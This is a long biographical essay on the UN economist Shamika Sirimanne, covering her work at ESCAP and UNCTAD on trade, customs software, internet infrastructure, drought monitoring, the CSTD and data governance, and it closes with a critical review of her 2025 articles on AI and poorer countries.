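# Shamika Sirimanne: her career as a development economist and UNCTAD technology director

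## Economics training and posts in Canada, Africa and Asia, to 2016

Shamika N. Sirimanne is a development economist who has spent most of her career at the United Nations. From 2016 to November 2024 she directed the Division on Technology and Logistics at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body in Geneva. In that post she also headed the secretariat of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), where governments discuss what new technologies mean for poorer countries. Her career matters to the debate on artificial intelligence and development because her staff prepared papers for governments taking up such questions, and she has also argued about AI under her own name. Before 2016 her work included growth forecasts, trade, the cost of discrimination against women, internet cables and drought.

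### Who decides and who writes at the UN

Before joining UNCTAD, Sirimanne worked in the secretariats of two UN regional commissions, the Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) in Addis Ababa and the Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) in Bangkok. Each commission serves the governments of its region. As at UNCTAD, member governments adopt resolutions, and the secretariat, the permanent staff, prepares the papers, runs the meetings and carries out what the governments have asked for.

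ESCAP's *Information and communications technology as critical infrastructure for enhanced e-resilience* (2014) is a typical product. It cites resolution 69/10, in which member states had told the secretariat to promote internet infrastructure and study the regulatory barriers to it, then presents an analysis and lists issues for a committee of governments to consider. It doesn't name the staff who wrote it. The large annual reports are also unsigned. For example, the library record for ESCAP's *Summary of the Economic and Social Survey of Asia and the Pacific* (2008) lists "UN. ESCAP. Secretariat" as the author.

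LIRNEasia, a research organisation in Sri Lanka, prepared the working paper *Building e-resilience* (Samarajiva, Zuhyle and Weerasooriya, 2015) for ESCAP "under the general guidance of" Sirimanne and a colleague. The paper carries a disclaimer that its contents should not be reported as UN views. Sirimanne's name on a working paper like this means that she supervised the work. Her own views are found in interviews and the few texts she signed.

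### Canada and the Economic Commission for Africa

Sirimanne holds a doctorate in economics and worked for Canada's finance department and the World Bank, according to her official UNCTAD biography, *Shamika N. Sirimanne*, which gives no dates and does not name her university. The Org, a website of staff profiles, lists a master's degree from the University of Toronto in 1989, a post as senior economist at Finance Canada from 1997 to 2001, a doctorate from Carleton University in 2001, and work at the UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) from 2001 to 2005. If these unconfirmed dates are right, she finished her doctorate while working for the Canadian government and left for Africa the same year. The profile omits the World Bank post, so it is unclear when she held it.

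According to UNCTAD, she led the economic policy team at ECA and the commission's flagship publication, the *Economic Report on Africa*. The Org lists her title there as Economic Affairs Officer, a standard UN title for a staff economist that doesn't rule out leading a team.

Going by those dates, she was at the Economic Commission for Africa when its *Economic Report on Africa 2004* (2004), on trade, appeared. The United Nations press release, *New Africa report urges industrial nations to play fair* (2004), emphasised rich countries' trade policies, though it also mentioned constraints of Africa's own making, and it gave average growth of 3.8 per cent for African countries in 2003. In the trade press, Cox (2004), in *UN report predicts positive regional outlook*, instead reported that active trade policy with gradual, targeted liberalisation had worked better than simply opening markets,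 and that Mauritius, South Africa, Namibia and Tunisia ranked as the most competitive economies.

Sirimanne repeated a finding from the 2003 edition in her own writing six years later. Uganda had set up a system to track public money from the budget to the school, and the share of education funding that reached schools rose from 13 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tracking system from that of other changes in those years. She used it to make the modest point that allocating money in a budget does little good if nobody checks where it goes.

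### Growth forecasts and the cost of discrimination

Her first documented work at ESCAP was in macroeconomics. UNCTAD credits her with leading the commission's macroeconomic policy work and its flagship report, the *Economic and Social Survey of Asia and the Pacific*. It also credits her with heading the commission's programme on trade facilitation, which means making it simpler, faster and cheaper to move goods across borders. The Org lists her as chief of the Socio-Economic Analysis Section until 2008, chief of the Trade Facilitation Section until 2011 and Secretary of the Commission until 2012, but this sequence is also unconfirmed.

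The 2007 *Survey* is the edition most clearly connected to Sirimanne, because she presented its findings to the press and later reused them under her own name. A special study in it estimated that discrimination against women cost the region $42–47 billion a year through restrictions on their access to jobs, and another $16–30 billion through gaps in girls' education. Corben (2007), in *Gender Discrimination Can Hit Growth*, quotes her giving both ranges and rounding the upper total to $80 billion.

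In the published example for employment, ESCAP's economists estimated how much more India would produce if women's share of its workforce matched that in the United States. UN Audiovisual Library's *UN / ECONOMIC AND SOCIAL SURVEY FOR ASIA AND THE PACIFIC 2007* (2007) gives the gain as $19 billion, with output 4.2 per cent higher each year and growth 1.08 percentage points faster. Malaysia and Indonesia would also gain a good deal, but China would gain less because so many Chinese women already worked.

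Those two percentages can't both describe the same yearly gain. A sum of $19 billion is 4.2 per cent of an economy of about $450 billion. India's economy was roughly that size in 2000 and more than twice that size by 2007, so the calculation probably used older data or constant prices. The estimate also rests on a larger assumption, that the women who entered the workforce would find jobs. It is best read as a rough size for the problem and can't be used to predict the return on any particular reform.

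In the same interview, Sirimanne said she expected Asia to withstand an American slowdown. "We see a lot of resilience in our economies," she said. ESCAP forecast growth of 7.4 per cent for the region's developing economies. She named exchange rates as the biggest challenge, because speculative capital was pouring into the region.

In *The gender perspectives of the financial crisis*, a statement to the UN Commission on the Status of Women, Sirimanne (2009) put growth at 8.8 per cent in 2007 and an estimated 6 per cent in 2008, and projected about 4 per cent for 2009. The hot money had left, but she thought the crisis had done the most damage through trade. South Korea's exports in January 2009 were 32.8 per cent lower than a year earlier. Her 2007 warning about capital flows proved more accurate than her confidence that Asia could withstand trouble in the United States.

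The statement carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's, which makes it the best guide to her thinking in these years. She compared the crisis with the Asian one of 1997, when the United States and Europe kept growing and the affected countries recovered by exporting. In 2009, their customers were in recession too, but Asian governments had larger reserves and sounder budgets, so they could spend.

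She was concerned about who would benefit from the stimulus spending. Women held most of the temporary and low-skilled jobs that firms cut first, and they were the majority of workers in textiles, clothing and electronics, where orders were collapsing. Stimulus packages relied heavily on public works, but men held 80 to 90 per cent of construction jobs, so a government could spend heavily on employment and largely miss the women who had lost their jobs. She proposed adding health, education and farm advice to the public works programmes, requiring banks that received central bank support to keep lending to micro-credit schemes, and tracking the money as Uganda had.

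She also asked for more investment in farming, citing the 2008 *Survey*, which had concluded that higher farm productivity could lift 218 million people, a third of the region's poor, out of poverty (UN News, *Neglect of agriculture in Asia leaves hundreds of millions in poverty*, 2008). She had worked in a finance ministry, and her argument against discrimination, unchanged from 2007, was suited to one. She called ending discrimination "smart economics", a source of growth when countries had few.

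### The Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway

*Sixteenth Meeting of the regional Interagency Working Group* (2012) lists Sirimanne as director of ESCAP's Information and Communications Technology and Disaster Risk Reduction Division by November 2012. ESCAP published the report with ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, and the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional telecommunications body. In her opening remarks at the meeting, held in Bangkok on 22 November, she called the region the most digitally divided in the world and highly prone to disasters, and said that its poor had not had a fair share of the benefits of new technology.

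UNCTAD writes that she "spearheaded" two programmes there. One was the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway, a plan to join the region's separate national internet cables into a single network. At the 2012 meeting, ESCAP proposed a joint study of the plan with ITU. Tiziana Bonapace, one of Sirimanne's section chiefs, set out the research for 2013, which was to map the main cables, find the missing cross-border links and estimate the cost of filling the gaps. Member states formally requested the work in resolution 69/10, at the commission's 2013 session. Sirimanne's division was already working on the idea by then, which partly supports UNCTAD's claim that she "spearheaded" it but doesn't establish whose idea it was.

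Most international internet traffic in Asia passed through Hong Kong, Mumbai, Singapore and Tokyo. Land cables between neighbouring countries were missing or limited. ESCAP found that established national carriers had often built the existing ones to feed traffic into their own undersea cables. A small internet provider in a landlocked country had to buy access to undersea cables through such a carrier, with little choice of seller.

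One way to lower that price is to add cross-border links and open them to every operator, so that carriers have to compete for the traffic. The other is to keep local traffic local through internet exchange points, where networks pass data directly to one another (peering). Without an exchange point, a message between two networks in the same city may travel to a foreign hub and back, and the operators pay for the international journey. ESCAP forecast that a connected regional network would bring "price declines", which was plausible where a single carrier had controlled the route.

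Some landlocked countries used little international bandwidth. In 2012, Turkmenistan used 400 megabits per second, less than half of what one gigabit home connection can carry, and Bhutan used 640. The ten landlocked developing countries on the Asian Highway, a road network across 32 countries, together used about 177 gigabits per second, more than two thirds of it in Kazakhstan. Asia as a whole had over a hundred times as much capacity a year later.

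ESCAP's staff suggested laying fibre along the Asian Highway, because a road already provides a legal right of way and a cleared path. The line they had in mind would have carried 100 gigabits per second, more than the nine countries other than Kazakhstan together used in 2012. But demand was growing so quickly, by 149 per cent in Uzbekistan that year, that it would soon have exceeded the line's capacity.

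The network also had to withstand accidents. In December 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan caused 21 faults in nine undersea cables, and eleven repair ships needed 49 days to mend them. The cables were separate but ran through the same stretch of sea. If a country has two routes, each out of service 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If one earthquake can break both, the second route adds much less protection. A land route helps because an undersea earthquake is unlikely to cut it.

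Land cables break more often than undersea ones, so sturdiness isn't why it helps. According to the same note, an undersea cable snapped somewhere in the world every three days and a land cable every 30 minutes, costing the world economy $26.5 billion a year. The source was a poster from Ciena, which sells network equipment, so the dollar figure in particular deserves some caution.

The layout of the links also matters. In a ring, each point connects to two neighbours, so traffic can go the other way round after a single break, but two breaks can split the ring. In a full mesh, every point connects to every other, so the network can still work after losing several links, but the cost rises steeply with the number of points. Ten points need ten links in a ring and 45 in a full mesh. ESCAP's staff leaned towards a mixture. They pointed to Japan, where the internet kept running after the 2011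 earthquake cut two major undersea cables, because the country had built a dense network with many alternative paths.

The case was weaker in some places. Fibre cost too much for many Pacific islands, and the staff looked to a newer generation of satellites in lower orbits. Some networks were also improving. In the 16 countries for which ESCAP compiled speed tests, the average share of data packets lost fell from 3.04 per cent in 2010 to 1.38 per cent in 2013. The 16 included none of the ten landlocked countries on the Asian Highway, which had the most to gain from the plan.

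### The regional drought mechanism

The other programme was a scheme for sharing satellite data on drought. Sirimanne seems to have inherited it at an early stage and developed it further, so "spearheaded" needs some qualification. An intergovernmental committee on space applications had begun discussing the idea in 2002, and ESCAP launched the scheme in Nanjing on 16 September 2010, according to ESCAP's *Enhancing regional cooperation, knowledge and capacity for disaster risk reduction* (2011). She was still in charge of trade facilitation then, if The Org has the dates right. The mandate grew while she was director, when governments asked the secretariat in resolution 69/11 to lead a regional plan for using space technology against disasters from 2012 to 2017.

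Many drought-prone countries have no satellites and few people who can interpret the images. The mechanism was meant to help them turn raw data into a usable warning in roughly five steps.

1. Satellites with a resolution of 250 metres to 1 kilometre scan large areas for signs of drought. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization already offered such data. At the coarse end one pixel covers 100 hectares, enough to flag a district but useless for a farm.
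2. The country asks for a closer look. Each member names two contacts, one in its disaster management authority and one in its space organisation, and the disaster authority makes the request.
3. An institution elsewhere in the region supplies images at 20 to 60 metres, at little or no cost. A pixel now covers between 0.04 and 0.36 of a hectare, about the size of a small field.
4. National staff check the images against rainfall, river levels, crop reports and records from earlier years. Brown land seen from orbit can mean drought, but it can also mean a recent harvest or an ordinary dry season.
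5. The disaster authority passes the result to ministries and local communities. An agriculture ministry could then decide which districts need water or seed before the crop fails.

The last two steps are the weak points. Although the images were free, a country had to set up its own distribution network before it could obtain them, and it needed weather stations and trained staff to check what they showed. These are the things a poor country is most likely to lack. ESCAP's staff saw the difficulty and planned training and advice, with priority for the least developed, landlocked and Pacific island countries. Each institution also shared images only as far as its own data policy allowed.

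At the ESCAP, ITU and APT meeting in 2012, her division described a trial that supports the same point. Staff had used a mobile satellite terminal to download images of the kind a small island state might need in a disaster. They concluded that finished maps and pictures were more useful than raw data, which was too large for the connection. A ministry with a slow connection and no analysts needs someone else to interpret the data.

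ESCAP's account of the mechanism dates from April 2011, seven months after the launch, and much of it is in the future tense. It is good evidence of how the scheme was supposed to work, but it was written too early to show how many warnings reached a ministry in time.

Sirimanne remained director of the division until 2016. According to her profile on The Org, she was also officer-in-charge of ESCAP's statistics division for a time in 2014 and moved to UNCTAD in June 2016.

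## Directing UNCTAD's technology division and the UN science commission's secretariat, 2016–2024

### Appointment and remit

UNCTAD Secretary-General Mukhisa Kituyi announced Sirimanne's appointment as director of the Division on Technology and Logistics on 7 June 2016, at D2, the higher of the UN's two director grades. UNCTAD (2016) expected her to join "shortly", so The Org's start date of June 2016 is plausible but could be a few weeks early. She had started by 16 November, when she told a meeting of governments in Geneva that it was her first with them as director. Kituyi also credited her with a UN network of experts on paperless trade, which ESCAP had started with the UN's commission for Europe. This work was useful preparation because the division spent most of its project money on customs software.

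The division's four branches cover technology and innovation policy, e-commerce and the digital economy, trade logistics (shipping, ports and border procedures), and ASYCUDA, the customs software programme. In *External evaluation of UNCTAD subprogramme 4*, Schwensen, Smed and colleagues (2026) assessed the branches' work from 2022 to 2025, including most of Sirimanne's last three years and the first year without her. They interviewed 51 people and received 129 survey responses, but their budget was too tight for visits to the countries concerned.

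### Where the project money went

A month before she left, Sirimanne told governments in *Review of technical cooperation* (2024) that her division had accounted for 61 per cent of UNCTAD's spending on technical cooperation in 2023. UNCTAD spent $57.3 million that year on technical cooperation, which is practical help to governments, such as software, training and advice. Her division's six products add up to 60.9 per cent of that total in the statistical annex to UNCTAD's yearly review (UNCTAD, 2024).

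| Product | Spending in 2023 | Share of UNCTAD's total |
|---|---|---|
| ASYCUDA (customs software) | $26,663,000 | 46.56% |
| E-commerce and the digital economy | $5,869,000 | 10.25% |
| Trade facilitation | $1,245,000 | 2.17% |
| Train for Trade (courses, mainly for port managers and trade officials) | $952,000 | 1.66% |
| Sustainable transport and logistics | $135,000 | 0.24% |
| Science, technology and innovation policy reviews | $34,000 | 0.06% |

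ASYCUDA took 76 cents of every dollar the division spent this way, and the science policy reviews took about a tenth of a cent. Governments will pay for customs software because it brings in revenue. According to Schwensen and colleagues, around two thirds of ASYCUDA's funding in 2025 came from member states. Reviews of a country's innovation policy bring in no such revenue and depend much more on donors. Sirimanne reported 161 formal requests for her division's help in 2023, of which 66 had no funding. UNCTAD reported more than 180 requests, with 73 awaiting funding, in *DTL SubProgramme 4*, a statement to governments in January 2026.

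The 61 per cent figure excludes research and support for intergovernmental meetings, which UNCTAD counts as separate kinds of work. It shows the size of the customs programme but very little about Sirimanne's part in technology policy.

### A customs declaration in ASYCUDA

Suppose a trader imports tyres worth $10,000. Before ASYCUDA, a customs broker would carry a file of papers from desk to desk. With ASYCUDA, the broker fills in one electronic declaration giving the goods' type, value, origin and weight. The software rejects the form if a required field is empty or a code is invalid. Otherwise, it works out the tax from the country's tariff table. If the duty is 10 per cent and the sales tax is 15 per cent of the value including duty, the trader owes $1,000 in duty and $1,650 in sales tax, a total of $2,650.

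The software then selects declarations for checks based on risk, using rules set by the customs service, such as stopping first-time importers or goods from a certain origin. The service usually adds a random draw so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. The software assigns each declaration to a coloured lane. Green means release without a check, yellow means that an officer examines the documents, and red means that someone opens the container. Many countries also use blue for goods that are released at once but audited later. The trader pays through a bank or online, the system records the payment, and customs issues a release order that the port or warehouse can see. Countries can arrange these stages differently.

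Most of the time saved comes from the green lane, because officers no longer have to check every shipment. The extra revenue comes from a fixed calculation, which leaves officers less room to bargain over the bill. But the software calculates tax only on the value the importer declares. If the importer undervalues the tyres at $6,000, ASYCUDA will correctly calculate $1,590, and the treasury loses $1,060 unless a risk rule or an inspector catches the false value.

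Zambia is the clearest before-and-after case. Schwensen and colleagues report that waiting times at its borders fell from several days to about one day. They relied on interviews with representatives of member states, so these figures are officials' recollections, not measured times. Other border reforms may also have helped. Even so, the fall is too large to put down to poor memory alone, and the evaluators had no programme of their own to promote.

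The results Sirimanne presented in 2024 were more precise but harder to interpret. Customs revenue at Baghdad's airport more than tripled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, and in the Gambia it rose 23 per cent in a year. She did not say who measured these changes, and customs revenue also rises when imports, prices or duty rates rise. She also reported that the time needed to process animal and plant permits in Timor-Leste fell by 86 per cent, a change that software alone could more plausibly produce.

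ASYCUDA grew steadily while she was director, from just over 80 countries in 2018 to 103 economies in 2023, 38 of them among the least developed countries. Schwensen and colleagues judged it the division's most effective and lasting programme, because customs services use it every day and many pay for its upkeep. A related system, which tracks relief consignments so that unwanted donations don't clog a port after a disaster, has done less well. It showed promise in Vanuatu, but few governments have been keen to pay for a system that collects no tax.

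The programme also fell short on gender equality, which Sirimanne had argued for since 2007. After an internal audit, ASYCUDA adopted a gender strategy in 2022 that aimed to raise the share of women among its staff from 15 to 50 per cent by 2029. The evaluators called the target unrealistic, partly because UNCTAD has little say over whom national customs services recruit, and their interviews suggested that the share had hardly changed.

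### Borders, ports and online trade

In a November 2018 statement on the logistics work to UNCTAD's Trade and Development Commission, Sirimanne (2018) said that trade costs in developing countries were on average 1.8 times those in developed ones. She blamed much of the problem on border delays and "informal payments". The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which commits governments to simpler border procedures, could cut trade costs by 9 to 23 per cent if they carried it out in full. About 70 per cent of its measures concern customs, so she saw customs automation as an early win.

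She thought getting ministries to work together was much harder. A "single window" lets a trader submit everything once, on one website, instead of applying separately to agencies such as customs, the health ministry and the standards office. Each agency has to give up its own forms and some of its control. Rwanda had connected more than 20 ministries and agencies this way, which Sirimanne credited to political will at the highest level. Her staff trained the national committees where officials and companies planned such reforms. They also gave training on points the agreement left unclear. Article 11, for example, calls for countries to appoint a national transit coordinator without defining the coordinator's duties, so the division ran a course on the role for African officials.

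There is some evidence that this helped. Between April 2022 and March 2026, 16 countries declared they had put parts of the agreement into effect early, and UNCTAD had supported ten of them. The count comes from the UNCTAD section that provided the support, and some of the ten might have managed without it. Progress on gender was slower. In 2018 Sirimanne said almost half of the national committees took no concrete action on it. Schwensen and colleagues cite a later UNCTAD study in which only 21 per cent reported any gender-related initiative. The two figures measure different things, but neither suggests that the training had changed much.

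She ended the 2018 statement holding a packet of cashew nuts. African farmers received between 88 cents and a dollar a kilo, she said, while a kilo sold in Geneva for $28 to $30. The comparison is somewhat unfair because farmers sell the nuts in their shells, and it takes roughly four or five kilos of these to produce a kilo of kernels. The farmer's share is therefore closer to a seventh than a thirtieth. Her point still holds. Shelling, roasting and salting are simple work, most of the value is added after the nuts leave the farm, and slow borders are one reason processing is unprofitable where the nuts are grown.

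The division ran a training network for ports in English, French and Spanish, with more than 50 member countries. Port managers in the network wrote about 200 case studies a year. The e-commerce branch assessed how ready countries were for online trade, including their payments, delivery and consumer law. By October 2024 it had assessed 34 countries and two regional blocs and helped to complete 13 e-commerce strategies. According to Schwensen and colleagues, governments were often slow to act on the assessments because they lacked money and staff and their ministries quarrelled. In 2024 the branch introduced an online tracker that assigns each recommendation to a named agency, which makes it clear who is responsible for a delay.

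### The Commission on Science and Technology for Development

Sirimanne also headed the secretariat of the CSTD, which dates from 1992. The UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which oversees the UN's economic and social work, elects the commission's 43 member states for four-year terms. Rebeca Grynspan, who succeeded Kituyi as head of UNCTAD, said in *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-seventh session (Opening plenary)* that UNCTAD had provided the secretariat since 1993. UNCTAD's opening statement to the 2026 session gives the period as 24 years, which would mean since 2002.

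In her first months Sirimanne (2016) described the commission as the UN's highest intergovernmental advisory body on science and technology for development. The commission works in a yearly cycle, and for 2016–17 it chose two themes, food security and new approaches to innovation. The secretariat drafted papers on them, a panel of members and experts discussed them in Geneva in January, and the full commission met in May. At the full session governments negotiate draft resolutions, which go to ECOSOC for adoption. Even after adoption, the resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore without penalty.

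The commission also follows up on the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, where governments set goals for spreading internet access and its benefits. It reviews progress every year, using a report that the secretariat helps prepare. At the 2024 session, the last of Sirimanne's directorship, members began work on the General Assembly's twenty-year review of the summit, due in 2025.

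Sirimanne's staff could set up projects when a member state offered to host or pay for them, though they had no power to regulate a technology or bind a country. China shared CropWatch, which monitors harvests by satellite and is similar to the drought scheme she had run at ESCAP. Japan hosted young scientists from developing countries at Okayama University, where the first of them completed a doctorate in September 2024. Thailand trained women researchers, and Portugal offered a programme on using satellites in city planning.

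In one example of such cooperation, the Philippines organised a workshop in Manila, the United States helped pay for delegates from developing countries, and UNCTAD brought in other CSTD members. Sixteen countries took part. Sirimanne could not attend, so she sent a message (*PH-US-UNCTAD Harnessing STI for Disaster Risk Reduction Workshop*). The message is undated, but she used the spelling "Türkiye", which the UN adopted in June 2022, so it probably dates from her last two and a half years in the post.

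The subject was close to her work in Bangkok. She described early-warning models that used cheap satellite data and phone apps that alerted the public, and she expected AI and machine learning to improve the models. She also warned that countries and communities differ in their ability to use such tools. This had been the weak point of the regional drought mechanism a decade earlier. The workshop could offer contacts and examples to copy, but governments would have to build and pay for any warning system that came of it.

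In 2016 Sirimanne told delegates that they might not be familiar with the CSTD and that she wanted to raise its profile. The evidence on whether she succeeded is mixed. In the survey by Schwensen and colleagues, 96 per cent of those with an opinion rated the commission's support for policy dialogue positively, but this was one of the subjects on which respondents most often answered "I don't know". Governments gave the commission a larger task shortly before she left, though nothing shows that she brought this about.

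### The working group on data governance

The task came from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that world leaders adopted at the UN in September 2024. Data governance means the rules on who may collect, use and share data and move it across borders. These rules differ widely between countries, and in paragraph 48 of the compact governments asked the CSTD to set up a working group on how to make them compatible. The group was to consider common principles, links between national systems, ways to share the benefits of data, and safe data flows across borders. It was to report to the General Assembly no later than the Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

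Sirimanne had left by the time the group took shape. In March 2025 the CSTD's bureau, the small group of members that steers it between sessions, settled on 27 states and 27 members from outside government. This is unusual for a commission that consists only of states. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists Peter Major of Hungary as chair, and the non-government members include Microsoft, Alibaba, universities and campaign groups.

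The members disagreed from the first meeting, in May 2025. They set aside the bureau's draft terms of reference and started again, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The United States argued that data governance was a matter for each country and that the group should limit itself to sharing information and training. It also opposed any mention of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Brazil, Canada, Indonesia and others wanted to keep the compact's wording. Many members wanted the report to include views on which members had not agreed, but the United States insisted that everyone must approve even a summary of the dissent.

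They reached a compromise in July. The group works by consensus, so its report may make the fewest recommendations on the most important subjects. Where members can't agree, the chair adds a note describing the different views without calling any of them the majority or the minority. This stops a single government from keeping a disagreement out of the report.

The work has taken longer than planned. The secretariat of the CSTD (2025) had proposed at most five meetings, with a report to the General Assembly before 10 September 2026. The group held its sixth meeting in June 2026 and scheduled a seventh for 8 and 9 September. It already had a "zero draft", a first text for negotiation. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a passage from this draft on how AI systems depend on the quality and origin of their data. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder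 working group on data governance* announces a meeting on 4 and 5 November 2026, still to prepare the report. The group has missed the secretariat's proposed date, but it can still meet the Assembly's deadline because the eighty-first session runs until September 2027.

A lack of staff probably made the group's work harder. The General Assembly's budget committee approved a mid-level post to support the group, but UNCTAD couldn't fill it because the UN was short of cash. In July 2026, Schwensen and colleagues were still recommending that UNCTAD fill the post.

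### Departure and successors

Sirimanne was director until 5 November 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which gives no reason for her departure. Two of the division's branch heads, Torbjörn Fredriksson and Angel González Sanz, took over the same day as officers-in-charge, a temporary role in which they take turns. Sirimanne had held the post for just over eight years and later became an adviser to Grynspan.

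UNCTAD's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the same two men in the same role, and UNCTAD does not appear to have named a permanent director since. The UN's cash shortage brought recruitment freezes in this period, which may have prolonged the vacancy, although neither annual report links the freezes to it.

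## What she has argued about AI and poorer countries

After leaving the directorship, Sirimanne published two articles on artificial intelligence through Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers worldwide. She signed both as senior adviser to UNCTAD's Secretary-General. In the first, from April 2025, she and a co-author asked governments to change the incentives that shape what AI companies build. In the second, which a newspaper published in January 2026, she and a different co-author advised poorer countries to use existing AI models.

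### Frontier technologies at UNCTAD

She had written about AI while she was director, but more briefly, as in her message to the Manila workshop on disasters. An opinion article she signed for the South China Morning Post in those years was about supply chains strained by wars and climate shocks.

UNCTAD set out its own position in the *Technology and Innovation Report*, published in 2018, 2021 and 2023, while she was director. The reports group AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotics, gene editing and solar power. The 2018 edition covered their possible uses in development, and the 2021 edition examined whether they would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The 2023 edition focused on green technology and recommended that poorer countries enter new industries early, before others had built up a lead. Sirimanne expressed the same concern about latecomers in her later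 articles.

The 2021 report introduced the frontier technologies readiness index, which combines five components to rank countries by how prepared they are to use and adapt these technologies.

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Share of people online; download speed |
| Skills | Expected years of schooling; share of workers in high-skill jobs |
| Research | Scientific papers and patents on frontier technologies |
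| Industry | High-tech goods and digitally deliverable services as shares of exports |
| Finance | Bank and other domestic credit to the private sector, relative to the economy |

UNCTAD puts the indicators on a common scale, since megabits and years of schooling can't be added directly. It then combines them using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights indicators by how they rise and fall together. The final score runs from 0 to 1. The weights reflect how countries differ, not how much each component helps a country adopt AI.

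In the 2025 edition of the index, the United States came first, with the maximum score, and India came 36th of 170 countries. India ranked 3rd for research and 10th for industry, but 99th for digital infrastructure and 113th for skills. Its large population helps its research rank, because the index counts papers and patents without adjusting for population. The infrastructure and skills ranks matter more for a rural clinic that wants to use an AI model.

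### The 2025 report on inclusive AI

UNCTAD devoted the whole 2025 edition to AI and published it in April 2025, five months after Sirimanne left the directorship. According to the acknowledgements, the work began under her guidance, but other people wrote and supervised it. She deserves some credit for starting the report, but its findings aren't hers.

The report groups the obstacles facing poorer countries under infrastructure, data and skills. A clinic can't rely on an online model if the power keeps failing. A model trained mostly on English text and data from patients in rich countries may do badly elsewhere, and someone there has to notice when it does. The three depend on one another, so a government that buys computers without training anyone may get little from them.

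Three of the report's figures have been widely quoted. The first is a projection that the AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. UNCTAD's *Ensuring AI benefits everyone is key to development in the global South* describes this as a 25-fold rise in ten years, which implies a market of about $190 billion at the start and average growth of about 38 per cent a year. The projection draws on commercial market forecasts, which vary with what each forecaster counts as AI. UNCTAD compares the total to the size of Germany's economy, but this gives only a rough sense of scale, because market size measures sales while GDP measures value added.

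The second figure is that 100 firms account for more than 40 per cent of business spending on research. It covers all research, including work on new cars and drugs, so it shows how concentrated corporate research is in general and doesn't measure who controls AI.

The third, that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs, comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund, who scored occupations by how far their tasks overlap with what AI can do and then counted the people employed in the more exposed ones. "Affected" therefore includes both doctors whom AI helps and clerks whom it replaces. The exposed share was about 60 per cent in rich countries and 26 per cent in low-income ones, so poorer countries faced less disruption on this measure but also had fewer jobs in which AI could help.

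### The April 2025 article with Xiaolan Fu

Sirimanne wrote the first article with Xiaolan Fu, a professor of technology and international development at Oxford. Project Syndicate's author page, *Xiaolan Fu*, dates the article to 1 April 2025, and Nepal News reprinted it two days later as *Will AI Close or Widen the Development Gap?* (2025).

Sirimanne and Fu argue that companies invest in automating work and in selling what they know about people because both make money. Public subsidies don't correct this, because governments often award them for technical merit, which tends to mean efficiency, and give too little weight to the social effects. Their example is the household robot. An ageing society needs robots that can help frail people safely through the day, but developers were working on ones that could run, jump and avoid obstacles outdoors.

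They estimated that venture capitalists put $131.5 billion into start-ups in 2024, and wrote that much of it was "chasing overhyped and speculative technologies like artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They wanted more money for narrower models that could assist radiologists or predict natural disasters.

Later evidence supports the positive half of this argument. Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026) that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. The benefit would be smaller in a country where few patients can get treatment after a diagnosis.

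Sirimanne and Fu's dismissal of general AI has held up poorly. In July 2025, three months after the article appeared, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. A single general model can also tutor a student and draft medical notes, so the research they wanted to fund less may produce some of the useful tools they wanted.

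"Speculative" is hard to defend as a description of research that was producing gold-medal scores in a contest for school students a few months later, although such a score doesn't mean that AI can do every job.

#### Cheaper models

The most hopeful part of the article is about cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, while a comparable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "apparently" cost a fraction of that. Sirimanne and Fu concluded that poorer countries might soon be able to afford technology that had been too expensive for them.

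The word "apparently" was justified, because DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. A country that wanted to repeat the achievement would need a much larger budget.

But a country can benefit from AI models without training its own. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even where these models trail the best closed ones, a health ministry rarely needs the latest system. Sirimanne and Fu were therefore largely right about access to good models.

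Running a large model takes expensive chips and steady electricity, even when its files are free. The supply of free models also depends on a few Chinese companies that could fall behind or stop releasing their work.

#### Tutors and training

Sirimanne and Fu expected large gains in education. They wrote that AI tutoring "increases engagement and improves outcomes" but did not cite a trial. They also cited a digital skills programme for women and young people as evidence that training can reduce income gaps. The programme comes from Oxford, Fu's university, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

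How much a tutor helps probably depends on how a school uses it. A student who asks it for answers may learn less than one who asks for hints, and a student without a device or a connection gets nothing from it. The article's general claim is too strong without a trial to support it.

The benefits could also be uneven. If the best-prepared students use a tutor most, it can raise a country's average while widening the gaps within each classroom, and an article about who benefits from AI should cover both effects.

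#### Shared rules

Because few poorer countries can do all this alone, Sirimanne and Fu recommend South-South cooperation, in which developing countries build and share tools suited to their own needs. They also want common rules, which the UN could help to shape through bodies such as the CSTD. They name four priorities:

- transparency, so that people can understand how an AI system reached a decision;
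- data sovereignty, meaning that individuals and countries control their own data;
- a ban on uses that undermine human rights;
- fair access to the technology.

They worry about mass surveillance, misinformation and abuses of rights, all of which involve people using AI against other people. They don't discuss the possibility of humans losing control of an AI system, and their proposed ban would do little about it, since it covers harmful applications that somebody has chosen to deploy. This omission is consistent with their view that highly capable general AI is mostly hype, which would give them less reason to plan for losing control of it.

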